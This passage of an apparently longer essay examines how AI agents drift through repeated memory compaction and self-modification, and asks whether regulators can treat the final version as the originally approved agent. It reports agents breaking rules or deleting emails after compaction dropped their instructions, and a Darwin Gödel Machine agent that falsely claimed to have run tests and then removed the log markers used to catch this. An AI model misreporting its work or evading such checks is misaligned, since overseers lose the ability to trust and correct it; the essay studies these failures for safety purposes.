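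This works only if ε is the amount by which each rewrite increases the distance from the truth. A reviewer who measures the distance between neighbouring notes can't add the results, because 1 minus the cosine doesn't obey the triangle inequality. A distance of 0.01 corresponds to an angle of about 8.1 degrees. After seven such turns in the same direction, the total angle is 57 degrees and the distance is 0.45, but the seven steps add up to only 0.07. After twenty turns the distance is 1.95, nearly the maximum, while the sum is 0.20. Angles do obey the triangle inequality, so a reviewer who wants to bound the total from the steps should record angles.

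Lam and colleagues offer a design and predictions but report no experiments. They expect drift to grow roughly in proportion to the number of updates in ordinary agents and to level off in agents with their safeguards. The prediction depends on the embedding model. If the model gives "likes mild spicy food" and "likes spicy food" nearly the same vector, the formula will show almost no drift at the step where the important word "mild" disappeared.

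### A hundred rounds of translation

In the longest of these chains, reported in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had a language model translate short English documents into another language and back for 100 rounds, each starting from the previous round's English version. They used 150 documents from each of three collections: news articles, book texts and film scripts. After every round, they measured how closely the new English version matched the original's wording and what share of its factual claims the original supported.

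In one news story, a lorry driver was fined because slabs fell from his vehicle and wrecked a £50,000 car. After two rounds of translation through Thai, the slabs had become a single slab. After ten, a bus was fined $50,000 because a rock fell off it. By round 50, the bus received $50,000 in compensation because a rock had struck it, and by round 100 the compensation went to a small car.

Average scores declined gradually. Factual accuracy on the news articles fell about five times as fast with translation through Thai as through French. A chain that mixed two models did worse than either model alone when translating through French. Through Thai, it did better than the weaker model and worse than the stronger one. Restrictive prompts and less random sampling reduced the distortion but didn't remove it.

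A gradual change in the average doesn't mean that each story changed gradually. At some point between rounds 10 and 50, the fine became compensation, and there is no halfway point between paying $50,000 and receiving it. A reader who compared the versions just before and after that change might well have noticed it. Other changes, such as several slabs becoming one, are easier to let pass. Mohamed and colleagues compared every round with the original but didn't report how similar neighbouring rounds were, so we can't tell from the scores how many of the 100 steps a reviewer would have approved.

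Translation also differs from consolidation because a translator should keep everything, while a summariser has to leave something out. The two main models had only 7 and 8 billion parameters, and stronger models may distort less.

### Instructions lost in one compaction

Some of the clearest evidence on compaction concerns instructions that should apply for a whole session. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete from an inbox, but not to act until the user said so. The software compacted the history once it passed 100,000 tokens. The user then sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails in 30 afterwards.

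Only 25 of the 100 summaries included the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summaries lacked it (37%) and in 2 of the 25 whose summaries included it (8%). When the user repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, ran a similar test with seven models and nine rules, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. With the full history in view, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, they broke the rules in 30% of cases, compared with 47% in runs where nobody had stated a rule. The rate after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. In a set of 81 compacted episodes that several AI judges reviewed, the agents never broke a rule that survived in the summary, but broke 40% of those that did not.

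Chen also edited the summaries directly. GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when he removed it from a summary, and the rate returned to zero when he restored it. An uncompacted history of similar content also caused no violations, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

He then let one model write the summary and another act on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules 7% of the time with its own summaries and 53% of the time with DeepSeek's, so its good result in the main experiment depended largely on how it writes summaries. For a reviewer, replacing the model that writes the summaries is therefore a step in the chain, even if the agent's main model, prompts and tools stay the same.

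The choice of test matters as much here as it did for compression. Violations rose by 50 points for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for general safety norms, because models refuse things like leaking a customer's personal data even without a written rule. The reviewer in the example chain, who counts refusals of requests for malware, might therefore see almost no change in an agent that has forgotten every instruction its owner gave it.

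A longer history also makes loss more likely. In Wang and colleagues' main experiments, which inserted one instruction into a long history, summaries kept only 17% of the instructions on average. On records of agents using tools, the share kept reached about 90% when the history was 10,000 tokens long and fell steadily as it grew to 100,000. Placing the instruction near the end or calling it important helped in most cases, but neither guaranteed that the summary would keep it. When Chen reduced the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%.

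### Several compactions in a row

Both of those experiments mainly test a single compaction, so the first and last versions they compare are also adjacent. A long-running agent may go through many compactions. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a theoretical paper on compaction, says that no existing benchmark scores repeated compaction in the way its theory requires. It predicts that errors will grow faster than the number of compactions when summaries are irreversible, and will stay level when the agent can recover the original text.

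In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) took 20 sets of instructions for coding agents from public software projects and compacted each one five times, using the compaction command of the coding agent Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6. After one round, 53% of the original safety rules remained, and after five rounds, 10% remained. Chen reports that rule violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds.

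| Experiment | Compared with | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, 100 rounds | The original text, after every round | Gradual on average, abrupt in single facts |
| Inbox, one compaction | The same session before compaction | Deletions in 0, then 30, of 100 sessions |
| Company rules, up to four compactions | The uncompacted history | Violations rise from 0% to 78% |
| Safety rules, five compactions | The original rules | 47 points lost in the first round, 43 over the next four |

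The loss of safety rules doesn't accelerate. After the first round, about two-thirds of the remaining rules survived each further round, on average. This doesn't refute the prediction, which is about task errors, because an agent that has lost a rule makes no error until it gets a request the rule would have blocked.

It isn't entirely clear how much of the decline comes from repetition. Zerhoudi and colleagues cut the text by half in each round. If each round halved the previous round's output, only about 3% of the text would remain after five, and almost any method would lose rules in so little space. A single cut to 10% reduced the share of surviving rules to 24%. But their own method kept 96% of the rules through five rounds and only 80% after a single cut to 10%, so the text probably didn't shrink as far as 3%. A fair test would compare five small compactions with one large one that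 ends at the same length.

Wang and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of the same trade-off. Suppose an agent compacts its history every 10,000 tokens, and each compaction has a 90% chance of keeping a given instruction. If the losses are independent, the instruction has a 35% chance of surviving ten compactions (0.9¹⁰). That is close to the 36% of instructions that one of the better summarisers kept in a single compaction of 100,000 tokens. Frequent small compactions would then look much safer at each step but leave the agent about as likely to forget the instruction. The real result could be better, since an instruction that survives one short summary may be easier to keep in the next, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

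A smooth curve can again hide abrupt changes. Suppose 100 agents have one rule each, and every compaction drops a third of the remaining rules. The number of agents that still have their rule falls from 100 to 67, 44, 30 and 20. The graph looks like steady erosion, although each agent either kept its rule or lost it in a single step. A reviewer who asked the agent about its rule before and after every compaction would find that step, but one who checked only whether the agent could carry on with its task might approve every compaction.

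Lost rules also tend not to come back, because a summariser can't restore a rule that is missing from the text it reads unless somebody repeats it. Losses therefore accumulate in one direction, and the reviewer can't assume that they will partly cancel out and leave a smaller total, as random steps would.

### Copying rules instead of summarising them

All three groups propose much the same remedy, which is to store the rules separately and copy them word for word into the context after every compaction. This removes the sorites for that part of the memory, because each copy is identical to the one before and so the last is identical to the first, however many compactions there are. Chen's version needed only about 47 extra tokens and brought violations back to zero in his main tests.

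The software still has to recognise a rule to copy it. Wang and colleagues used a small language model to find instructions in the user's messages, and it found between 90% and 95% of them. Zerhoudi and colleagues sort every line of an agent's instructions into five types, from safety rules, which must keep their exact wording, to records of past events, which the software may discard. Rules that look like plain facts are the hardest to recognise. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" contains no "must" or "never", but an agent that loses it may recommend amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. A model that sorted sentences by type recognised such statements as safety rules 62% of the time. When the researchers instead asked it whether removing the sentence could make some action unsafe, the rate rose to 90%.

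The software sorts each line only once, so these mistakes don't accumulate with the number of compactions. They can be hard to see, though, because Zerhoudi and colleagues measured survival among the lines their software had labelled as rules, so a rule it missed at the start doesn't count as lost.

Exact copying works better for short instructions than for the rest of what an agent learns. A memory that copied every event word for word would soon be as long as the history it was meant to replace.

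### An identity that consolidation cannot rewrite

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift*, apply exact equality to the agent's identity. They have in mind robots in hospitals, factories and warehouses, where an auditor certifies a particular agent. If nightly consolidation changed that agent, the auditor would in principle have to recertify it every morning.

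Their solution is to define the agent's identity by a *manifest*, a record with seven fixed fields, one of which stands for the list of the agent's approved capabilities. The software calculates a *hash* of the manifest, a short code that changes if even one character of the manifest changes. It is practically impossible to find two different manifests with the same hash, so the auditor treats two versions as the same agent if their hashes are equal.

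The software records the robot's experiences in a separate log that it only adds to. Consolidation reads this log and writes general facts into a second store. Suppose the robot has dropped glass cups when gripping them at 15 newtons but picked them up successfully twelve times at 25. Consolidation turns these events into a recommendation of 25 newtons, with a confidence level and a pointer to the supporting evidence. The software that plans the robot's actions can read the recommendation but can't edit it.

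Qin and colleagues prove that the agent's identity hash stays the same after any number of consolidations, because consolidation writes only to the store of facts and the hash doesn't depend on that store. Equality of hashes is also transitive, unlike matching within a threshold. In a small test, the hash stayed the same after two rounds of consolidation and changed when the researchers altered one field of the manifest.

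The guarantee covers only the manifest. In another of their experiments, a simulation of 1,000 decisions about whether to grasp an object, a planner without consolidated facts tried to grasp every time. A planner with them tried in only about 544 cases and avoided most of the attempts that would have failed. This was a large improvement, but it also changed the agent's action in nearly half of all decisions, while its identity under this definition stayed exactly the same.

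Consolidated facts could just as well make behaviour worse. If someone planted false records in the log, the robot might learn to grip too hard, and its hash would still match. Qin and colleagues assume the log is trustworthy. They acknowledge that behaviour may drift over years as facts accumulate, but they regard this drift as the purpose of learning and advise operators to monitor it. Operators can also replace the planner, which is a separate component. Unless one of the seven fields records which planner is in use, a different model could run under the old identity.

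A hash can also be too sensitive. Correcting a spelling mistake in one field produces a new hash, and therefore a new identity, even if the robot does exactly what it did before. The hash doesn't show how large a change was, since a one-letter correction and a complete rewrite both fail to match.

An auditor can use the hash to establish that nobody has edited the certified commitments since v0. To find out whether the robot still keeps them, she has to test its behaviour, which again requires choosing a distance and a reference. The two checks can support each other. If the rules are part of the manifest, the software can confirm before each action that the text in the agent's context matches the certified version, which would catch the losses that Chen and Wang and colleagues found after compaction. It would not catch an agent that breaks a rule still in its context, as happened in 2 of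 the 25 inbox sessions where the instruction survived.

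## When the agent chooses its own changes or alters the test

A chain of small changes can end badly even if the agent chooses every step, gains something it wants each time, and knows exactly how far it has come. Such a chain is harder to stop if the steps also change what the agent wants, or the test someone uses to check the agent.

### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn described the simplest case in *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990). A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between adjacent settings. Each week he may leave the dial alone or advance it by one setting for $10,000, but he can never turn it back. Every week he seems to have a good reason to advance, since he gets more money for pain that feels no worse. But if he always does so, he ends up with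 $10 million and so much pain that he would gladly give up the money to return to 0.

His preferences are therefore circular. He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. In Luce's semiorders, a clear preference is always transitive even though indifference isn't. Here, the money turns his indifference between neighbouring settings into a preference for the higher one, so his preferences are no longer transitive.

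Quinn also lets the man try all the settings before each weekly choice, so he can feel how much worse his current setting is than 0. He is like an agent that knows its drift from v0. The puzzle remains because, even if he notices that setting 400 hurts, 401 feels the same and pays more.

Quinn argues that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point before he starts and stop there, even though the next setting will still look better. This means giving up the principle that a rational person always drops a plan when a better option becomes available.

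In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman argue that the self-torturer doesn't need an exact stopping point. His long-term project, such as living without serious pain, is vague in the same way as "heap". No single advance ruins it, but enough of them will. Many ordinary projects are similar: a writer can take any one evening off and still finish her book, but she can't take every evening off. On Tenenbaum and Raffman's view, the self-torturer must stop somewhere in an acceptable range, but no particular setting is rationally required. He can act irrationally over a thousand weeks without making a mistake in any particular week.

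The two answers differ if he planned to stop at 100 and finds himself at 101. Quinn would say he has abandoned a plan he had good reason to keep. Tenenbaum and Raffman would say he may have done nothing wrong, as long as he still stops in time. Their view seems more accurate about the man, because setting 101 doesn't ruin his life. But it is less useful to someone deciding whether to allow setting 102, because the same permission applies again. An exact limit is easy to check, even if nothing important happens at that setting.

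One might also object that each small increase in current must add a little pain, since together they produce agony. If so, the man could stop when the added suffering from the next increase would outweigh the $10,000. It is disputed whether pain can get worse without feeling worse, but an agent's refusal rate can certainly get worse without anyone noticing. Each step in the example chain adds ten harmful answers per 1,000 requests. An operator who can say how bad a harmful answer is can weigh that harm against the step's benefits.

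### Gandhi's pills

The self-torturer's values never change; he hates pain as much at setting 1,000 as he did at the start. In "Schelling fences on slippery slopes" (2012), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a chain that does change the chooser's values. Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to commit murder. He would refuse a pill that turned him into a murderer at once, but this one leaves him with 99% of his reluctance, which is still plenty, and he could do a lot of good with the money. The offer is then repeated. Gandhi now minds murder slightly less than he did before the first pill, so he is more willing to take the second, and after that he is more willing still to take a third.

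The slide sometimes stops partway, though. Suppose the original Gandhi values the harm from the nth pill at n times a fixed dollar amount. After k pills, he values all such harm k% lower than he originally did. He takes the next pill whenever he currently values its harm at less than $1 million.

| Harm of the nth pill, as the original Gandhi sees it | Pills the original Gandhi wants to take | Pills he ends up taking |
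|---|---|---|
| n × $95,000 | 10 | 11 |
| n × $49,000 | 20 | 27 |
| n × $33,000 | 30 | all 100 |

In the first row, the harm grows faster than his concern about it fades, so he stops almost where he wanted to. In the last row, his concern fades so quickly that he never refuses a pill. He ends up with $100 million, having done harm he would originally have valued at $167 million.

Foresight only partly helps. If every version of Gandhi can predict what the later ones will do, and a single refusal ends the offers, he would stop at 43 pills in the last row. The original Gandhi would still prefer to stop at 30, because after subtracting the harm, he values stopping there at $14.7 million and stopping at 43 at $11.8 million.

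Alexander suggests that Gandhi set a limit before he takes the first pill and arrange a heavy penalty for crossing it. He calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people who can't talk to each other settle on the same option because it stands out. Gandhi might choose 95% of his original reluctance. Nothing special happens at 95%, but once he has committed to it, it stands out from 94% and 96%.

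Committing to a limit in advance works in both stories because it takes the decision away from someone who will always find the next step attractive. The self-torturer can perhaps rely on his own resolve, since his values will be the same when he reaches the limit. Gandhi has more reason to let someone else enforce it, because the pills may weaken his wish to keep his commitment.

The exact position of the limit is often arbitrary. Anyone who wants to cross it can truthfully say at each step that one more will make very little difference. People therefore sometimes choose a limit that stands out, such as taking no pills at all, even if they have to give something up. For an agent, "never edits the code that tests it" stands out, while "refuses at least 90% of harmful requests" does not. The 90% limit is still worth having, since software can enforce an arbitrary number as strictly as any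 other. But committing to a limit protects the agent's values as they were at the time, including any mistakes in them.

### When the agent supplies the test

A limit of 90% also depends on the test used to measure the refusal rate. Suppose the agent in the example chain tests itself by picking out the requests it considers harmful and counting how many of those it refuses. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, v0 recognises 950 and refuses them all, so it scores 100%. v20 recognises only 750, but it refuses all of those and also scores 100%. Every version in between scores 100% too, so none falls below the limit.

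Comparing v20 directly with v0 may not solve this. If v0 also refuses the 750 requests that v20 considers harmful, both versions score 100% on v20's test. But on v0's test, v20 scores only 79% (750 out of 950). The reviewer therefore needs the original test as well as the original agent.

Zhang and colleagues saw an agent interfere with its test in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Some of its agents claimed to have run software tests that they had not run. The researchers used markers in the logs to detect these false claims, and rewarded versions that made fewer of them. One version removed the markers instead of fixing the problem. The researchers discovered this because they could inspect the recorded changes to its code.

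### Updates that disturb the labels

Perrier describes this kind of change with operators, which are rules that turn one state of a system into another. A state consists of weights on the system's parts, and three operators act on it:

- The *update* operator U changes the state.
- The *difference* operator D gives each part a label, which makes it possible to tell the parts apart.
- The *self-representation* operator R builds the system's description of itself from those labels.

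Two operators *commute* if their order makes no difference. For U and D, this means the commutator, [U, D] = UD − DU, is zero, where UD means applying D first and then U. If they commute, the update may change the agent, but the labels still apply as before.

Suppose an agent keeps text in two folders, "rules" with label 1 and "suggestions" with label 2, and an update swaps their contents. Write e₁ for a sentence in the rules folder and e₂ for the same sentence in the suggestions folder. Then

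U(D e₁) = 1 × e₂, but D(U e₁) = 2 × e₂

If the agent labels the sentence before the swap, the sentence keeps the label for rules when it moves into the suggestions folder, but if the agent labels it afterwards, the sentence gets the label for suggestions. The order matters, so U and D don't commute. An update that only gave every rule 10% less weight would commute with D.

Perrier represents a criterion of identity by a *projector* Π, which keeps the part of the state that makes the system the one it is and removes the rest. The criterion is *unconditional* if Π commutes with U, D and R. It must also be non-trivial, so Π can't keep everything or nothing. The two-folder agent has no unconditional criterion, because the only non-trivial projectors that commute with D are "what is in the rules folder" and "what is in the suggestions folder", and the swap turns each into the other. A criterion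 that averages the two folders would be unchanged by the swap, but it wouldn't commute with D. Perrier calls identity "supplemental" when it depends on choosing which of the operators the criterion must commute with.

His main theorem concerns the agent's description of itself. If R combines D with operators that commute with U, using only sums and products, then

[U, R] = Σⱼ Aⱼ [U, D] Bⱼ

where the Aⱼ and Bⱼ are operators that depend on how R combines its ingredients. Every term contains [U, D], so if updating disturbs the labels, it usually disturbs the self-description as well.

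The theorem allows for terms that cancel or vanish. In the example, suppose the self-description adds each folder's label to the label of the folder it swaps with. Both folders then get 3, and the self-description commutes with the update, but only because it no longer distinguishes rules from suggestions. Some individual states may also be unaffected. If the agent had a third folder that the update didn't touch, a state entirely in that folder would get the same description in either order.

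The algebra also doesn't show that every agent of this kind lacks an unconditional criterion, only that one is no longer guaranteed. Suppose an agent has four folders, and an update swaps rules with suggestions and the task log with the contact list. U and D don't commute, but the criterion "what is in the first two folders together" commutes with both, and also with R if the self-description uses only the labels. Perrier's conclusion that no such criterion exists unconditionally in strong self-modification goes beyond his proof. His supporting result also requires Π to commute with [U, D], but any Π that commutes with both U and D already commutes with UD − DU, so this requirement excludes no further candidates.

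Perrier's argument is about systems that can alter the tests they use to distinguish their own features, and whose self-models describe those features through the same tests. He connects this class with existing systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine and Promptbreeder, which evolves prompts together with the instructions for changing them. Nobody has measured U, D and R for a real agent. Even if somebody did, finding that two operators don't commute wouldn't show how much the agent had changed, since this can happen with either a trivial relabelling or a complete replacement of the tests.

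Perrier's dilemma is more useful in practice, and it doesn't need the algebra. Either the update can't change the structure that identifies the agent, so identity depends on something outside the modification, or it can change that structure too. A reviewer can choose the first option by keeping her tests on a server the agent can't write to.

### Changes that weaken the guarantee of learning

A self-modifying agent's test results can also stop predicting how well it will do on new cases. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* describes this as the "utility-learning tension," in which a change may improve the agent's score on the evidence at hand while weakening the conditions that make such scores reliable.

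This guarantee is called *PAC learnability* (short for "probably approximately correct"). A family of predictors is PAC learnable if, given enough examples, the learner will very likely find a predictor almost as good as the best in the family, whatever the distribution of the data. For yes-or-no predictions, a family is PAC learnable only if its *VC dimension* is finite. The VC dimension, a measure of the family's flexibility, is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way.

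In the paper's example, an agent classifies numbers between −1 and 1 by the sign of a polynomial, and allows itself a polynomial one degree higher whenever that improves its score. Polynomials up to degree d have a VC dimension of d + 1. Suppose v0 uses degree 0 and each step adds one. Then v20 can fit any labels on 21 training examples, even random ones, so a perfect score on them would be no evidence that it could label a new example correctly.

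The paper proves that the guarantee survives if and only if the *union* of all the families the agent could reach under its own decision rule has a finite VC dimension. Limiting each family separately isn't enough. A family with a single predictor has a VC dimension of zero, but infinitely many such families can together contain every possible predictor. A reviewer who checked only that each version was simple enough could therefore miss that the guarantee had failed. An earlier version of the paper stated the condition for each family separately, and the latest version corrects this.

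A second theorem describes an agent that destroys its own guarantee by repeatedly making changes it prefers. It assumes that the agent values extra flexibility for its own sake, and that some change is always available that makes the family more flexible without fitting the evidence any worse. An agent that cared only about its score might stop once the score no longer improved. The theorem shows that rational choices can lead to this failure, but not that they usually will.

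The proposed safeguard is a rule called Two-Gate. It accepts a change only if:

- the error on a separate validation set falls by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest measurement error that the agent allows for and τ is a chosen margin
- the new family stays within a fixed larger family whose VC dimension is below a limit set for the amount of data

If each measurement is off by at most ε, the two together can exaggerate the improvement by at most 2ε, so the true error falls by at least τ with each accepted change. With ε = 0.02 and τ = 0.01, the measured error must fall by at least 5 percentage points each time, so an agent that starts with a measured error of 30% can make at most six accepted changes on the same validation set. Requiring a measurable improvement each time rules out a long series of unnoticed losses in overall accuracy, but it doesn't protect a particular behaviour, such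 as refusing harmful requests, unless that behaviour has its own limit.

For an agent that keeps the same family but changes how it trains, the paper gives a limit that depends on the sum of the steps. Under certain conditions, the expected gap between the error on new data and the error on the training data is at most

(2LG/m) × M × e^(βM)

M is the sum of the step sizes in training, and m is the number of examples. L and G limit how steep the loss can be, and β limits how quickly its slope can change. The exponential factor appears because each step can magnify the effects of earlier ones. With β = 1, raising M from 1 to 5 makes the limit about 270 times as large. The step schedule also must not depend on individual training examples, but a self-modifying agent might well adjust its steps in response to them.

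Reducing memory can also remove the guarantee of learning. The family of rules "answer yes if the number is at least k", with one rule for each whole number k, has a VC dimension of 1 and is easy to learn on an ordinary computer. But a learner with a fixed number of memory states can't distinguish infinitely many values of k, so no amount of data guarantees that it will succeed.

These results assume that the data come independently from a distribution that never changes. An agent that trains on its own answers breaks this assumption. The paper also requires either that the agent can't alter the Two-Gate rule or that every alteration keeps the same limit on flexibility. Perrier's dilemma presents the same choice. An earlier version of the paper reported experiments, left out of the latest version, in which an agent that expanded without limit ended with a test loss of 0.409, compared with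 0.350 for an agent with a cap.

### Evidence from agents that change themselves

Most published experiments on self-modifying agents test the agent at too few points to follow a whole chain of versions.

| Experiment | What changed | When the researchers tested it | Follows a chain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Code around the model | Each new version | Yes, for coding ability |
| Shao and colleagues' self-training | Weights | Every ten of 200 training steps | Yes, for safety |
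| Shao and colleagues' distilled strategies | Memory | Before and after three rounds | No |
| Restored self-description | Prompt and memory | Once in each of four conditions | No |

The Darwin Gödel Machine provides a full record of versions and their scores, but those scores don't show whether an agent became more willing to write harmful code. Shao and colleagues' self-training experiment measured safety along the way, and the decline they found is the best evidence here of gradual change for the worse. Neither shows that neighbouring versions matched on a stated test while the first and last did not. Showing that would require an equivalence margin and comparisons of each version with both its predecessor and v0.

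In Tallam's experiment (the last row of the table), a cautious agent became decisive and stayed partly decisive after he restored its original self-description. GPT-4.1 mini did five tasks, such as deciding whether to approve a suspicious payment, and GPT-4.1 graded its answers from 1 to 7.

| Condition | Decisive style | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Fit with current self-description |
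|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious description, no memory | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive description, no memory | 7.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive description, with memory | 7.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Cautious description restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Tallam uses the first column to calculate the fraction of the change that remained, (5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68. The same calculation gives 0.94 for both thoroughness and awareness of uncertainty. So the restored agent was nearly as careless about uncertainty as it had been before the restoration, although its self-description again included an instruction to be careful.

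It is less clear that this was a lasting effect of the edited self-description. The agent built up its memory while users told it things like "speed and momentum matter more than completeness in the first response". An agent with the cautious description might have remembered the same requests and become decisive too. The experiment has no condition that tests this, so it can't separate the effect of the edit from that of ordinary user preferences.

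Tallam draws a wider conclusion, which he calls the ratchet problem. A change in one layer of an agent, such as its self-description, affects what it stores in deeper layers, such as memory and weights. The longer people wait before reversing the first change, the less the reversal achieves. He scores how hard each layer is to govern as

g = μ × c × (1 − r) / (o + 0.05)

where μ is how often the layer changes, c how strongly it affects later behaviour, r how easy it is to reverse, and o how easy it is to observe. His example values give 0.90 for weights, 0.61 for memory and 0.02 for the self-description. He presents them only as illustrations, and the order is sensitive to them. If weights were twice as easy to observe as he assumes (0.30 instead of 0.15), their score would fall to 0.51, below memory.

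His practical advice doesn't depend on these numbers. He recommends reviewing an agent as often as its deepest changing layer changes, and comparing its behaviour with a baseline instead of judging each edit separately. He would also separate an agent's permission to change itself from its permission to act.

Reversing a change is easier if the reviewer has stored complete versions. In Tallam's experiment the weights never changed, so restoring the self-description and also deleting the memory would have recreated the original condition exactly. But a complete rollback also removes everything useful the agent has learned since, so an operator who wants to keep some of it has to decide which memories are safe to keep.

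## Deciding whether the last version is still the same agent

Suppose the operator keeps v20 in service instead of rolling it back. The regulator who approved v0 must now decide whether her approval covers v20. She knows that refusals have fallen by twenty points, but that doesn't tell her which of three incompatible claims to reject or reinterpret: that each version is the same agent as the next, that being the same agent is transitive, or that the last version is not the same agent as the first. Philosophers have tried every option on the heap and the ship of Theseus. Åkerman (2012) wrote in *Contextualist Theories of Vagueness* that no solution which preserves most of our intuitions had been generally accepted, and the dispute continues.

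### Denying that v20 is a different agent

The regulator could reject the last claim. A person who grows careless over twenty years is still the same person, and v20 might likewise be the same agent as v0, but in a worse state.

*The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* makes a similar argument about minds. It considers a range of procedures that all produce the same artificial brain, atom for atom. At one end, tiny devices replace the neurons slowly, a few at a time. In the middle, they replace all the neurons at once. At the other end, a machine scans the brain and builds the copy somewhere else. If identity survived at only one end, it would have to stop at some exact speed or distance, or fade out over a range of them. The paper finds no good reason to believe either, so it concludes that identity survives at both ends or at neither. It doesn't count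 this as a sorites because whether the ends differ is still in dispute.

Some changes to an agent fit this argument exactly. A company can move v0 to a new server file by file or in a single copy, and if the results are bit-for-bit identical, the speed of the move shouldn't matter. The argument doesn't cover v20, which is not a duplicate of v0, but its point about endpoints still applies, so the regulator needs a reason to think that a fall of twenty points ends one agent and starts another.

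If we deny the last claim, it is hard to know where to stop. After 75 more steps of the same size, v95 refuses nothing, and the operator could then replace the language model a little at a time. If small steps can never produce a different agent, the approval of v0 covers every version that small steps can reach.

### A boundary somewhere in the chain

Many theories of vagueness keep the last two claims and reject the first. The boldest is *epistemicism*, which holds that vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't find. Timothy Williamson is its best-known defender. On this view, some version, perhaps v11, is the last one that is still the same agent as v0. The sorites fails because one of its twenty steps is false.

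Williamson explains our ignorance with a "margin for error". On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, we can know that a vague word applies to something only if it also applies to things that differ very slightly. If v11 is the last version that is still the same agent as v0, nobody can know that v11 is the same agent, because v12 differs by only one point and is not the same agent. A regulator who says that v11 is the approved agent would then be right only by luck.

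Epistemicism keeps ordinary logic intact, but even its defenders admit it is hard to believe. Williamson holds that speakers' dispositions to use a word fix its boundary. The Encyclopedia objects that nobody can fully know those dispositions or how they determine the boundary. The objection seems stronger for "same agent", since few people have had to apply the phrase to software that rewrites itself. An epistemicist could reply that dispositions also cover cases speakers haven't met yet.

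*Supervaluationism* replaces the one hidden boundary with many admissible ones. A statement is "super-true" if it is true on every admissible boundary and "super-false" if it is false on every one. Suppose the admissible boundaries place the last version that is still the approved agent anywhere from v5 to v14. Then it is super-true that v5 is the approved agent and super-false that v15 is. For v6 to v14, the claim is neither super-true nor super-false.

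On each of these definitions, exactly one step crosses the line, so it is super-true that the agent changes identity somewhere. But it is not super-true of any particular step that the change happens there. Many people find this hard to accept, because they expect that if it is true that the change happened somewhere, it must be true of some particular step that it happened there. The regulator also has to decide which definitions are reasonable. If the earliest reasonable line comes just after v5, she can ask why it could not come just after v4.

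### Degrees of truth

Both of these theories put two neighbouring versions on opposite sides of a line, either one real line or each of many possible ones. Nicholas Smith calls this the "jolt problem". *Tolerance and degrees of truth* (Cobreros, Égré and colleagues, 2022) describes his solution, which replaces true and false with degrees of truth from 0 to 1. If two things are very similar in the relevant respects, statements that apply the same vague word to them must have very close degrees of truth. This differs from Priest's fuzzy identity because Smith's degrees apply to statements that use any vague word.

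As an illustration, let the statement "this version is the approved agent" lose 0.05 with each step, from 1 for v0 to 0 for v20. Smith gives "if A, then B" the larger of two values: 1 minus the degree of A, and the degree of B. "If v0 is the approved agent, so is v1" is therefore true to degree 0.95. The conditionals get weaker towards the middle of the chain:

- "If v9 is the approved agent, so is v10" has the value max(1 − 0.55, 0.50) = 0.50.
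- "If v10 is the approved agent, so is v11" has the value max(1 − 0.50, 0.45) = 0.50.

Smith counts an argument as valid if its conclusion is true to degree 0.5 or more whenever all its premises are true to a degree above 0.5. The sorites is valid by this rule, but it doesn't support its conclusion because two of its premises aren't above 0.5, although the other eighteen are.

The regulator would then say that v20 is not the approved agent at all and that v10 is the approved agent to degree 0.5. But the theory doesn't require the degree to fall at a constant rate. If it fell slowly at first and quickly later, the halfway point might come at v15 instead. And since an approval either applies or doesn't, she would still have to choose the degree at which it lapses, which brings back a sharp boundary.

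### Boundaries that move

The boundary may also depend on context. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Delia Graff Fara's theory that a vague word has a sharp boundary, which moves with the speaker's interests and never falls between the similar cases she is comparing. While the regulator compares v7 with v8, their similarity matters most to her, so the boundary must lie somewhere else, perhaps between v12 and v13. When she compares v12 with v13, the boundary moves again. Each of her twenty verdicts of "same agent" can be correct when she gives it, but there is no single context in which all twenty are correct.

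This explains why every step looks convincing. It also fits disagreements like the one over the hospital's retrained triage system, where the provider and the clinicians may each be right relative to their own interests. But Jason Stanley has questioned whether vague words express properties that depend on interests. A law can hardly depend on them either. If the regulator's approval covers v8 only while she is comparing it with v7, the operator doesn't know whether it may run v8.

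*An observer-based approach to the sorites paradox*, the March 2026 proposal, focuses on when people observe a change rather than on what interests them. It represents a changing object as a function that gives the form a particular observer sees at each moment. When she isn't watching, the function has no value, and statements about the object are undetermined for her. An object changes *imperceptibly* with respect to a property if anyone who sees it at two consecutive moments gives the same verdict on that property both times.

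The main result is that an observer can change her verdict about a gradually changing object only if she stopped watching it between verdicts. If she watched at every moment, each verdict would match the one before it, so her last verdict would match her first.

Suppose the regulator checks v0 to v9, then checks nothing until v14. She may now say that it is a different agent. A colleague who checked every version would have to say that even v20 was the same agent as v0. Their verdicts depend on which versions they checked, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either verdict.

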